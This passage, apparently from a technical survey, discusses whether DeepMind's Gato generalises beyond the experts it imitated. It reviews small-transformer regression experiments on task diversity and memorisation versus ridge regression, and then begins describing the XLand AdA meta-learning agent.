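The short context window cannot fully explain, for every task, why Gato did not learn from demonstrations. The cart and pole task needs no images, so a timestep would take only seven tokens: five observed numbers, a separator and one action value. The window would fit 146 timesteps, enough to show a good part of a swing. If Gato had learned to learn from demonstrations, it might have shown some sign of it there. Its training never required this, so a longer window would have removed the obstacle that Reed and colleagues identify, but Gato might still not have been able to use the extra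 room.

To keep up with the real robot arm, Reed and colleagues cut Gato's context to a length of 1, apparently a single timestep. This left no room for a demonstration, so Gato chose each movement using only the current camera images and sensor readings. That caused no problem while the only goal was to stack the red block on the blue one. Stacking blue on green required a different movement with the same blocks on the same table, and nothing in the input indicated that the goal had changed, so the new goal had to be trained into the weights.

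## The dispute over whether Gato is more than the experts it copied

Broad training clearly helped Gato on only two of its four held-out tasks, and it could not learn a new goal from a prompt. Its release in May 2022 still set off an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with roughly the range and flexibility of a person. *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), an opinion piece published by The Next Web on 13 May, found nothing in the paper that pointed towards AGI. The next day Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and co-author of the paper, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

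De Freitas used "scale" unusually broadly in his thread, which The Next Web reprinted. He wanted bigger models, but also safer, faster and more efficient ones, with better memory, more kinds of input and new kinds of data. He wrote that solving these problems would deliver AGI. By this definition, the short context that kept Gato from learning from demonstrations is also a scaling problem. His claim is hard to test because nearly any engineering advance would count as scaling. It mainly rules out the view that AI needs philosophical work on symbols, which he dismissed in the same thread.

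His colleagues were more careful. *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*, an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes two of his co-authors on whether Gato was heading towards AGI. Jackie Kay compared such predictions to predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed said only that he hoped the field would get there someday. *Deepmind: Is "Gato" a precursor for general artificial intelligence?*, an article in The Decoder, reports that another DeepMind scientist, Murray Shanahan, accepted that scaling might be enough but saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. The Gato paper's main evidence on scale compares three network sizes on trained tasks, so it gives him little reason to change his mind.

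*DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that after Gato's announcement that spring, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected AGI in 2035, about a decade earlier than before. Gato may account for only part of the shift, because the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model PaLM had also just appeared.

### The sceptical argument

Oliver Sourbut made the most detailed case against Gato's generality in *Gato's generalisation*. He wrote it as a devil's advocate and warned that his considered view might differ. With its steps made explicit, the argument runs:

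1. Gato learned its control tasks by copying specialists.
2. Copying gives a network no ability that the specialists, taken together, lack.
3. Training on many tasks helped Gato learn a new one only when some of them closely resembled it.
4. Therefore Gato is no more general than the set of specialists.

Sourbut accepted that Gato was "multi-purpose" and thought it might be a valuable new technique for distillation, but he objected to calling it a step towards general ability.

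A machine-learning researcher commenting on LessWrong illustrated the conclusion by comparing Gato to a storage bucket, a folder on a cloud service, that holds all the specialists and a short script that picks which one to load. The researcher thought Gato was no more of a generalist than that. In the researcher's view, Gato had packed many specialists into one network, and adding text data was like uploading a poor language model to the same bucket, which did nothing for the others. The opinion piece in The Next Web similarly compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. Both comparisons describe network A from the first section, with its stored routines.

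The argument assumes that Gato could have become more general only through copying or transfer, and leaves out combining skills. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *A generalist agent* wondered how Gato would handle a task such as stacking objects and composing a relevant poem. A script that loads one specialist at a time cannot make the poem fit the stack. A network with both skills in the same weights might manage it, and success would distinguish it from a collection of separate specialists. Reed and colleagues report no such test.

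Sourbut also guessed that Gato could learn to recognise each family of tasks by its mixture and order of tokens. An Atari timestep, for example, is mostly image squares followed by a button press, while a Meta-World timestep is a row of numbers. Gato could then tag the task internally and process it with weights that serve mostly that task, though Sourbut called this separation of weights the most speculative part of his guess. He expected any transfer to come from shared ways of representing images and other inputs, not from a general ability to plan.

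The clusters that Reed and colleagues found in Gato's internal activity are consistent with this view, but they are weak evidence for it because a network that shared skills widely across tasks would also have to distinguish between those tasks.

### Demonstrators that nobody can run

It is nearly true that Gato copied specialists on its control tasks, though people produced its text and images. Replies to the storage-bucket comment argued that this was an accident of one experiment. Behaviour cloning needs only recordings, and the demonstrator could be:

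- a person, such as a pilot who flies a drone through a warehouse;
- a search program that takes too long to run in practice;
- a specialist that its owners have deleted or will not share;
- a specialist that relies on information available only inside a simulator.

In these cases there may be no workable set of specialists to use instead. In Gato's own training, for example, the script that demonstrated BabyAI needed information hidden from players. Gato learned to play those tasks without that information, which the script could not do.

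This is a good reason to copy, but it does not make the copy general. A network that learned 596 separate routines from human pilots and from specialist models that were later deleted would still be network A. DeepMind had also trained most of Gato's demonstrators itself, so for most control tasks it could have used the separate specialists instead.

A single network does save users from choosing among hundreds of files. MIT Technology Review called Gato a small but significant advance over AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that had to forget Go before it could learn chess. But two copies of AlphaZero could play both games without forgetting either. Adding a game to a collection of separate networks means adding a file, while adding one to Gato means more training, which can damage its old skills. A commenter on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* pointed out that mixing old recordings into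 the new training reduces this damage.

### Copies that outdo the original

The explainer *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* argues that scaling alone would not let Gato outperform its experts on diverse tasks, because it learns by imitating them. A commenter called this a common mistake. An imitator can leave out a demonstrator's random slips, combine the strengths of several demonstrators, or learn from only the best recordings. Some related models also take a desired reward as input, so a user can ask for a higher reward than any demonstrator achieved.

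Gato could use only some of these methods. Suppose an expert presses the right button nine times in ten and a random wrong one otherwise. A perfect copy that always takes the most probable action would always press the right button, but one that samples actions according to their probabilities, as Gato does, would make mistakes as often as the expert. Gato was also trained without rewards, so users could not prompt it to aim for a higher one. Most of its tasks had a single demonstrator, so there were few different strengths to combine. It did benefit from selection, since Reed and colleagues left out the demonstrators' weaker episodes.

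The commenter estimated that Gato equalled or beat the expert on about a third of its tasks, and added that the fine-tuned Gato outperformed its demonstrator at stacking unfamiliar shapes. The researcher who proposed the storage bucket replied that the demonstrator had not trained on those shapes, so it was a baseline to beat and not the best expert available.

The disagreement partly depends on what "ability" means. If it means the score at a given Atari game, the premise is false, because a copy can outscore its demonstrator. But playing one game better doesn't make a copy able to play another. To refute the sceptics, a copy would need to learn new tasks more readily than its demonstrators could, and neither example is evidence of that.

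### Four tasks and a small model

The cartpole result is an exception to the claim that only closely related tasks helped. Gato's defenders, however, mostly argued that weak transfer was to be expected, given that DeepMind had tested only a few tasks, on small networks with a short context.

*DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* cites an estimate by Lennart Heim that training Gato would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM. A commenter on the explainer compared Gato to the first GPT language models, which often did worse than specialised systems, and expected larger versions to transfer broadly, as larger language models had. On LessWrong, one of Gato's defenders said that significant transfer would have been surprising in such a small model trained on so few tasks.

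This defence shows that transfer could come later, but not that it is likely. If a model of Gato's size was never going to show much transfer, its failure to do so is weak evidence against de Freitas, but Gato offers little support for him either. His case therefore rests on the record of language models, and in 2022 it was unclear whether control would follow the same pattern. Size may not be the only factor, since the experiments in the next section show that the number of different training tasks can also change what a transformer learns.

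Sourbut denied that Gato was small for what it did. DeepMind's earlier Atari system, DQN, used a separate network for each game, each with little more than a million weights. It also had a quarter of the practice that Gato's Atari demonstrators had, and needed far less computation per step. Fifty-one such networks, one for each game in the standard set, would together have fewer than 100 million weights, under a tenth of Gato's 1.18 billion. The comparison is loose, because DQN was not one of Gato's demonstrators and Gato had hundreds of other tasks to learn, but Gato was still small only by the standards of language models.

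### The closest specialist as the baseline

The researcher who proposed the storage bucket also had an answer to the hope that transfer would grow. To train a model like Gato on copied skills, someone first has to train the specialists. A person with a new task could therefore skip Gato, take the specialist whose task is most similar, and spend the whole budget on fine-tuning that. If this is the alternative, the generalist needs to beat more than a network trained from scratch. The relevant difference is

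D(k) = S_all(k) − S_closest(k)

where S_all(k) is the generalist's score after fine-tuning on k demonstrations, and S_closest(k) is the score of the closest specialist after the same fine-tuning.

Suppose that after 10 demonstrations of a new task, a network trained from scratch scores 20%, the generalist 60% and the fine-tuned specialist 70%. The generalist's transfer gain, G(10), is 40 points, but D(10), its score minus the specialist's, is −10 points. Pretraining helped the generalist a great deal, but the specialist was still the better choice, and it would usually take less compute to fine-tune because it is smaller.

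The simulated stacking test came close to this comparison, and pretraining on stacking alone generally worked better in that test than pretraining on everything. The researcher described a range of pretraining options, from one closely related task, to a family of similar tasks, to all available data. Gato was at the all-data end, and the researcher expected the best choice to be somewhere in the middle.

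This baseline is fair when a close relative exists and is easy to identify. The closest Atari specialist to Boxing is less obvious. Finding it might mean fine-tuning dozens of specialists, and the comparison should count that extra training. Specialists also have fixed inputs and outputs. One that reads joint angles cannot take camera images without a change to its design, while Gato accepts anything that can be converted to tokens. For a task unlike any in the set, even the closest specialist may do no better than a network trained from scratch. A generalist would be most useful on such tasks, but its advantage there depends on the broad transfer that Gato mostly failed to show.

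The two sides were also asking different questions. The researcher wanted to know whether a practitioner would have a reason to use a model like Gato. One respondent said they were more interested in whether transfer would appear as such models grew. A poor result for D(k) in 2022 answers the first question for Gato but doesn't show whether transfer would appear in larger models.

### The experiments Sourbut asked for

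Sourbut proposed several experiments that could have settled parts of the dispute. DeepMind does not appear to have published follow-up tests of Gato, so most progress has come from work on other models.

| Proposed experiment | What it would test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out more tasks, including several Atari games and tasks unlike the training data | Whether transfer extends beyond close relatives | Researchers have tested more held-out tasks on later models, but apparently not on Gato |
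| Compare Gato's size and computation per step with those of its demonstrators | Whether Gato is an efficient form of distillation | No published comparison known |
| Pretrain without image data, and without either image or control data | Whether the benefit of captions and text comes mostly from learning to process images | No published result known for Gato |
| Identify the task from the network's internal activity at different layers | Whether Gato tags tasks, and how early | Partly covered by the clusters in the original paper |
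| Find the patterns of activity that stand for particular tasks | How such tags might direct the processing | No published result known for Gato |

Sourbut wrote that meaningful success on tasks unlike the training data would substantially change his mind. The later work on held-out games and robot tasks, covered below, therefore matters most to his argument.

The clusters are only a partial answer to Sourbut's question about task tags, because they come from halfway through the network. He wanted to know whether a simple classifier could identify the task from early layers, or even from the input tokens alone. If it could, clusters deeper in the network would be unsurprising. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepMind has not released Gato's weights, but they could run similar experiments on the openly released model in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*.

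He also raised a problem that he had no experiment to test. Almost any kind of training moves weights away from their random starting values, and this "burn-in" might make later learning faster even if the network has learned nothing relevant. This alone could explain some of a generalist's gain over the from-scratch baseline. Gato's results suggest that the effect was not large. Pretraining on text and images should also provide burn-in, yet it gave no advantage on cartpole swing-up and made assembly worse. Burn-in may still have helped, with the irrelevant training cancelling out the benefit.

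### Marcus on unreliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on deep learning alone, raised a different objection in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, a reply to de Freitas. He argued that Gato and other large models combined moments of brilliance with complete incomprehension. His example, in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, was a photograph of a baseball pitcher. Gato's first caption was correct, but its next two described players who were not in the picture.

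Marcus argued that networks had grown from millions of weights to trillions but still made the kinds of error that critics had described in 1988. He also doubted that past success with more data was a reason to expect it to solve every problem. He thought AI should take more from the study of the human mind, and he has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols.

Gato was trained on captioning, so the baseball example does not show how it would handle a new task. A model can be reliable without being general, and the reverse is also possible. A collection of flawless specialists would be perfectly reliable but have no special ability to learn another task. Marcus's complaint would still apply to a more general model that learned new tasks quickly but failed one attempt in five.

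Marcus's concern about unusual circumstances is closer to the sceptics' argument. In Scientific American, he describes a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign until the driver intervened. The car could recognise people and stop signs separately, but failed when they appeared in an unfamiliar combination. This is a failure on something new, but in a different system, and the article has no comparable test of Gato. The article also overstates Gato's results by describing it as having worked well on all the tasks DeepMind reported. Gato scored less than halfway from random play to expert performance on nearly a quarter of its control tasks.

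Emmanuel Kahembwe, an AI and robotics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that the hype around tools like Gato harmed the field because other interesting topics went underfunded, a criticism that may be true whether or not Gato can generalise.

### What "general" should mean

Much of the disagreement about whether Gato was a step towards AGI came from the word "general", which can mean performing many varied tasks well or being able to learn tasks outside the training data. Jacob Andreas, a researcher at MIT, accepted in MIT Technology Review that Gato was a generalist because it could do many things, but said AI was still far from adapting meaningfully to tasks that differed from its training.

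One participant in the LessWrong discussion *A generalist agent* called Gato "sub-human-level AGI", while another replied that it was only mimicking. The first then asked about a much larger Gato that could automate every job in the economy, but only after training on each one. Such a model would cover every existing job but could not do one invented the following year. The sceptic expected Gato to improve steadily with scale, but thought most of its intelligence would come from the demonstrations rather than the learning algorithm.

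Breadth is also hard to measure. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* asks whether a general intelligence would need thousands of tasks or millions, and whether anyone could list them. It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, believed there is no such thing as general intelligence, because humans are specialised too. He preferred human-level AI as a goal and, according to VentureBeat's *Is DeepMind's Gato the world's first AGI?*, expected it to require new concepts as well as larger models.

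DeepMind researchers later combined the two meanings in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates systems separately for performance and generality. A "competent" AGI must match at least the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so breadth alone is not enough. But the paper does not specify exactly which tasks belong in the range or what proportion a system must master, so it is unclear how much learning new skills counts.

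*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, is more specific. It requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. Most of the ten, such as general knowledge and mathematics, concern what a system can already do. Two bear directly on learning: on-the-spot reasoning about unfamiliar problems and long-term storage of new information. Full AGI requires a score of 100%, and a system that could not store anything new would score at most 90%. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored a little under 60% overall and zero for memory storage.

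The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), uses a looser criterion. In his opinion, AGI has already arrived, because language models turned out to be broader than the purpose they were originally trained for, while earlier systems such as AlphaGo each had a particular purpose. He proposes no test. Gato would be hard to classify by his criterion, since its developers trained it for hundreds of particular purposes at once.

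The 2025 definition provides tests, but the sceptics' argument helps explain a weakness of any fixed set of test problems. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar problems, and a high score for on-the-spot reasoning may then reflect stored routines. The score is evidence of learning only if the problems are new enough that stored routines would not solve them, and checking that requires knowing what the model was trained on.

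## Small transformers trained on few or many regression problems

Nobody can say exactly how a model like Gato would behave on a new task if it had only a collection of stored routines, but in linear regression a short calculation gives the equivalent behaviour. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared that behaviour with the behaviour of small transformers trained on anything from a few dozen regression problems to about a million. Transformers trained on few problems behaved as the calculation predicted for a model that had memorised them, while those trained on enough problems could solve new ones, even though memorising would have given them a lower training loss.

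### One hidden vector per problem

Each problem has a hidden weight vector w, a list of eight numbers. An input x is another list of eight numbers, and its output is

y = w · x + noise

where w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The transformer reads an input, its output, another input, its output and so on, up to 16 pairs. It predicts each output from the pairs before it. Any improvement along the sequence is in-context adaptation.

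Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M weight vectors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every training sequence used one of these vectors with fresh inputs and noise, so no sequence repeated, but the same hidden vectors recurred throughout training. The researchers then tested the transformer on new vectors drawn from the same distribution.

Researchers in this field call each vector a task. It is closer to an instance under the stricter definition in the first section, because the problems differ only in these eight numbers.

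### The memoriser and ridge regression

One way to predict is to keep the M training vectors in memory and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors of vector wᵢ on those pairs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the p's add up to 1. This method is called the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or "memoriser" for short. No other method has a lower average error on the training tasks.

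Ridge regression works from the pairs alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X has one row for each input, y lists the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. That term pulls the estimate towards zero, which guards against fitting the noise when there are few pairs. The training vectors do not appear in the formula, so ridge can also fit vectors outside the training set. Ridge has the lowest possible average error on new vectors from the normal distribution.

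An example with a single input number, where w is just a slope, shows how much the two estimates can differ. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the stored slopes are 1 and −1, and the new task has a slope of 3. The first pair is x = 1, y = 3. The stored slope of 1 predicts an output of 1, so its squared error is 4 and its weight is e⁻², or about 0.135. The slope of −1 misses by 4, so its weight is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The weighted average of the stored slopes is therefore 0.995. With one input number, the ridge formula is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), which gives 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5.

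After ten such points, ridge gives 30 / 11, or about 2.7. The memoriser still gives about 1, and more data will not raise this above 1, because a weighted average of 1 and −1 cannot be larger than 1.

| Actual slope | Points seen | Memoriser | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (new) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 (new) | 10 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| 1 (stored) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 1 (stored) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

On the stored slope, the memoriser is more accurate than ridge, especially after a single point. Training uses only stored slopes, so it always favours the memoriser. It is therefore surprising that a transformer would ever learn ridge.

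### The diversity threshold

Up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memoriser, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, they did better than the memoriser on new tasks and gradually approached ridge regression.

To locate a threshold in this gradual change, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per task while holding the number of tasks, M, fixed. The extra practice encouraged memorising up to a point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but above that point it made the transformers more like ridge. Lack of exposure is not an obvious explanation, since in the standard run of 128 million sequences, a transformer with 32,768 tasks still met each one about 3,900 times.

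The transformer did better on new tasks than a blurred memoriser, which spreads its guesses around each training vector, even when the researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on those tasks. They made this comparison because a network that stores thousands of vectors imprecisely could do the same, and this could help on new vectors without any general method. They also tested vectors partway between two training vectors. At the midpoint, the transformer did no better than the memoriser with 32 training tasks, but it did as well as ridge regression with 32,768.

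A transformer above the threshold had learned a method that works for the whole distribution its tasks came from. When Raventós and colleagues drew the vectors from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, the transformers matched the best estimator for that distribution instead. The storage-bucket picture of Gato does not fit such a transformer, because a script that picks among stored vectors would behave like the memoriser.

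Several things move the threshold:

- **The size of the vectors.** It was roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 numbers per vector, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. The space of possible vectors grows exponentially with their length, so the transformers needed far fewer tasks than it would take to cover that space.
- **The capacity of the network.** A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because it could then store more vectors. Widening the larger transformer had no effect.
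- **Weight decay.** This penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

### Beyond the training distribution

The new vectors in this test came from the same source as the training vectors. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni tested transformers on functions of a different kind from those in training, which is closer to a new task in the strict sense. They trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of function families, including linear functions of all 20 input numbers, linear functions of only two of them, and sine waves.

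A transformer trained on both linear families predicted each about as well as a transformer trained on that family alone. It apparently identified the family from the examples. The transformers trained on one family did badly on the other. This result is more favourable to a generalist than Gato's on Atari, where a network trained only on Atari did better.

The researchers then added a straight line to a sine wave and gave the sum to a transformer that had been trained on lines and waves separately. Its predictions were good when one component dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves with extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only around 100 of the about one billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

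This failure is less serious than it sounds, because nothing in the training data indicated that lines and waves could be added together. Even a learner that had perfectly recovered the distribution behind its training data would have had no reason to consider a sum. But the failure does limit what the regression result means. A transformer can learn a full distribution of tasks from a finite sample, but whoever designs the training still determines which families of functions that distribution contains.

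*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports some extrapolation within linear problems. The training vectors all pointed within a certain angle of one direction, and the test vectors pointed roughly the opposite way. Transformers failed the test until that angle reached about 120 degrees, whatever the length of the vectors. That range covers three quarters of all directions in three dimensions and more in higher dimensions, so the transformers handled unseen directions only after training on most of the others.

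### Whether the ability lasts

Transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first learn to behave like ridge, then come to behave like the memoriser. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracked two-layer transformers through training. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new vectors fell towards ridge's level, then rose to the memoriser's. With 362 or more, the transformers kept behaving like ridge until training ended. This threshold is far lower than 16,384, but the study used different networks and noise, and it measured behaviour at the end of training instead of the effect of extra data.

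Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal as a trade-off between error and complexity. Ridge is one short procedure, while the memoriser needs every training vector, so a network finds ridge first and pays for the storage later. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, put the trade-off into a formula for the logarithm of the odds that a transformer memorises:

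log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's training loss is than ridge's, and ΔK is a penalty for the memoriser's extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each method needs. The constants α and γ, and a third inside ΔK, were fitted to trained transformers. Early in training, N is small and the penalty outweighs the first term, so the formula favours ridge. Later the first term becomes larger than the penalty, and the formula favours the memoriser. More tasks make ΔK larger and ΔL smaller, which delays this switch. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. With the three constants fitted, the formula predicted the outputs of their regression transformers very closely. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more.

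Researchers disagree about whether transformers trained on many tasks eventually turn to memorising them. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for four times as long and saw no reversal above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that such transformers only move towards the general method, and show a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity. However, their curve comes from a simpler problem, estimating the mix of balls in an urn, so it does not directly test the regression claim. The theory that Carroll and colleagues use also predicts that ridge should always give way to memorising eventually, but their transformers did not show this, and they leave the reason open.

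Limited storage may be one reason transformers generalise when trained on many problems. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) replaced regression with Markov chains, rules that give the probability of each next symbol from the current one. Transformers trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them without first learning the general method. With more chains, they generalised first and memorised later. This delay grew so steeply with the number of chains that the researchers estimated, by extrapolation, that memorising would end at around 7,000. Beyond this number, the network apparently cannot store the chains reliably. A separate count of how many chains the networks had memorised agreed with the estimate.

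The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the network learns a general circuit relative to one that memorises. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading.

The researchers also looked inside the memorising networks and found that they work much as Sourbut guessed Gato might. One layer averages information from the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, and a later layer uses this summary to look up the stored rule. When the researchers replaced one sequence's summary with another's, the network predicted using the rule for the second sequence's chain.

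### Whether the number of tasks is what matters

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that ridge is roughly a partly learned version of the memoriser. They worked out the order in which kernel machines, which are simpler learners with fixed features, learn the parts of the memoriser. Kernel machines first predict from the average training task, then approximate ridge, and finally learn the finer corrections that pull each estimate towards a stored vector.

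The slopes of 1 and −1 show how this can happen. If all n points have x = 1 and their outputs sum to s, the memoriser's estimate is tanh(s), a curve that levels off at 1 and −1, while ridge's is the straight line s / (n + 1). On the two training tasks alone, the straight line through zero that best predicts the slope from s is also ridge's. Its gradient is the average of slope × s divided by the average of s², which is n / (n² + n), or 1 / (n + 1). A learner that fits the straight part of the solution before the curve will therefore pass through ridge on its way to memorising.

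Two tasks are enough here because the slopes 1 and −1 have the same mean and variance as the normal distribution, and the best straight line depends only on the mean and variance. Turnbull and Simon did the same in three dimensions with four carefully chosen vectors. A network with fixed random features learned to handle new vectors almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after a billion samples.

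They then trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 vectors. The sets had the same mean and covariance but differed in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. All three transformers first approached ridge. The one trained on ordinary random vectors memorised earliest, the one trained on vectors with reduced excess kurtosis memorised later, and the one trained on vectors with no excess kurtosis stayed with ridge for the whole run. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of storage needed cannot by itself explain the difference in timing.

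Turnbull and Simon think what matters is how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution, not how many there are. A larger random sample of tasks usually resembles that distribution more closely, but a designer who chose the tasks deliberately might need far fewer than the thresholds suggest.

### Tasks built from parts

Training on a few tasks can also be enough when tasks share components. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks that chain T steps, each chosen from D possible operations, for a total of Dᵀ tasks. It proves that a suitable learner can handle nearly all of them after training on about D ln(100DT) random ones. With ten operations and five steps, that is 86 training tasks out of 100,000. The proof assumes unlimited examples of each training task and a learner that searches for the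 best-fitting operations, so it does not guarantee that a transformer will generalise this well.

In their first experiment, the input was ten bits, and the output was whether the bits at two secret positions differed. The transformer had to work out from examples which of the 45 possible pairs of positions was being used. Transformers that saw only inputs and final answers stayed barely above chance on held-out pairs, no matter how many other pairs they trained on. When the examples also included the intermediate step, which reveals the bit at the first secret position, the transformers became nearly perfect on held-out pairs as the number of training pairs grew.

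Compositional structure can thus greatly reduce the number of training tasks, but in this puzzle the transformers also needed more help with each example. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly reports that placing examples of the subtasks earlier in the context can help transformers with unseen combinations. Abedsoltan and colleagues show that a badly chosen set of training tasks can leave a transformer unable to do the remaining tasks, even if the set includes almost all of the family.

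### From regression to language models

None of the thresholds can be converted into a number for a large model. They vary with the length of the vectors, the size of the network and the training settings, and, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks that could be counted. It is also unclear which measure of diversity to use. Besides the number of vectors, their directions and their kurtosis, diversity can be measured by the subspaces that the vectors occupy. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this measure and finds that more diversity can speed up learning.

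The exact comparison also cannot be made for models trained on web text, because it requires knowing every training task and the distribution the tasks came from. Without that information, no one can calculate what a perfect memoriser would answer, so researchers have to use held-out tasks instead. The regression transformers also trained only on tidy sequences of examples from one task at a time, which are rare in ordinary text.

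The effect of size is equally hard to predict. Larger networks memorised more in several of these experiments, but large language models also train on far more varied data, which works against memorisation. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence on task diversity comes from settings much narrower than in-context learning in general. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to move closer to language by sorting their numbers into bins and feeding them to a transformer as tokens, but they could not get the training loss to fall significantly.

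## XLand agents: training on many tasks in order to adapt to new ones

A transformer trained on enough regression problems learned a method that also worked on new ones. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) aims for the same result in agents. The agent trains on many tasks, attempts each one several times and remembers its earlier attempts, so it earns the most reward by learning each task quickly.

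*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind used this method to train AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. AdA learned in XLand, a family of computer-generated 3D worlds whose rules change from task to task, and could then adapt to unseen XLand tasks within minutes. It spent almost all of its training working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, whereas Gato had learned by copying expert play.

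### Memory that outlasts an attempt

AdA trained in episodes of one to six attempts at the same task. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory until the end of the episode. Its weights were fixed at test time, so any improvement between attempts was in-context adaptation.

One test task shows how much this memory can help. Only one of three spheres creates the object the player needs when picked up, and the player has 10 seconds, enough time to reach just one sphere. On the first attempt, the player can only guess, and will be right one time in three. Without memory, the success rate stays at one in three, but a player who remembers the earlier guesses can succeed two times in three on the second attempt and every time on the third.

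Early exploration can be worthwhile because training maximises the total reward over all attempts, though later rewards count somewhat less. Suppose a safe strategy earns 4 points per attempt, while searching for a better one earns nothing on the first attempt and 10 points on each attempt after that. The safe strategy earns more if there is only one attempt, but over three attempts it earns 12 points and searching earns 20.

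AdA apparently did not learn to explore more when it had more attempts left, even though its input includes that number. Its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight. Bauer and colleagues suggest that exploring the same amount in both cases may be the best policy in XLand, or that discounting later rewards made AdA give too little weight to later attempts. In many XLand tasks, a player earns nothing until it discovers a hidden rule, so it has good reason to explore even when it has only one attempt.

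### How XLand generates a task

An XLand task consists of a world, which is a terrain with objects in it, and a game. The game has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and usually some production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. When the condition is met, the objects named in it disappear and others may take their place.

For a single player, the generator builds a game in four steps:

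1. It picks a goal at random.
2. It adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order to create the objects in the goal.
3. It adds up to ten distracting objects, along with dead-end rules that can destroy something the player needs.
4. It hides some or all of the rules from the player.

The objects come in four shapes and three colours, and the conditions concern whether things touch, are near each other, are in the player's hand or are in view. Even these few options allow at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, from which Bauer and colleagues drew a pool of 25 billion. AdA received a first-person image, a coded version of the goal and the visible rules, its last action and reward, and the time remaining. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds.

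Agents learn little from most random tasks, which are too easy or too hard. The training system therefore kept an archive of tasks on which AdA still predicted its future reward badly in the last attempt, and often had AdA train on them again. A smaller network, trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, also guided AdA for the first four billion steps. The main single-player version had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps.

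### One task, attempt by attempt

Wrong Pair Disappears is one of the test tasks that DeepMind's researchers wrote by hand. The player must hold a black cube, but the world does not contain one. One of the two hidden rules creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. The terrain limits visibility and has drops that the player cannot climb back up.

On the first one or two attempts, AdA tries different combinations of objects until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. A dead end ruins that attempt, but the objects return for the next one and AdA can remember what happened. Once it has found the combination that works, it takes a more direct route to the right objects and combines them sooner. By the eighth attempt, its average score is close to that of a version fine-tuned on the hand-written tasks. AdA never had more than six attempts at a task during training,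 so it was also using its memory over a longer period than it had in training.

### Held-out tasks and human players

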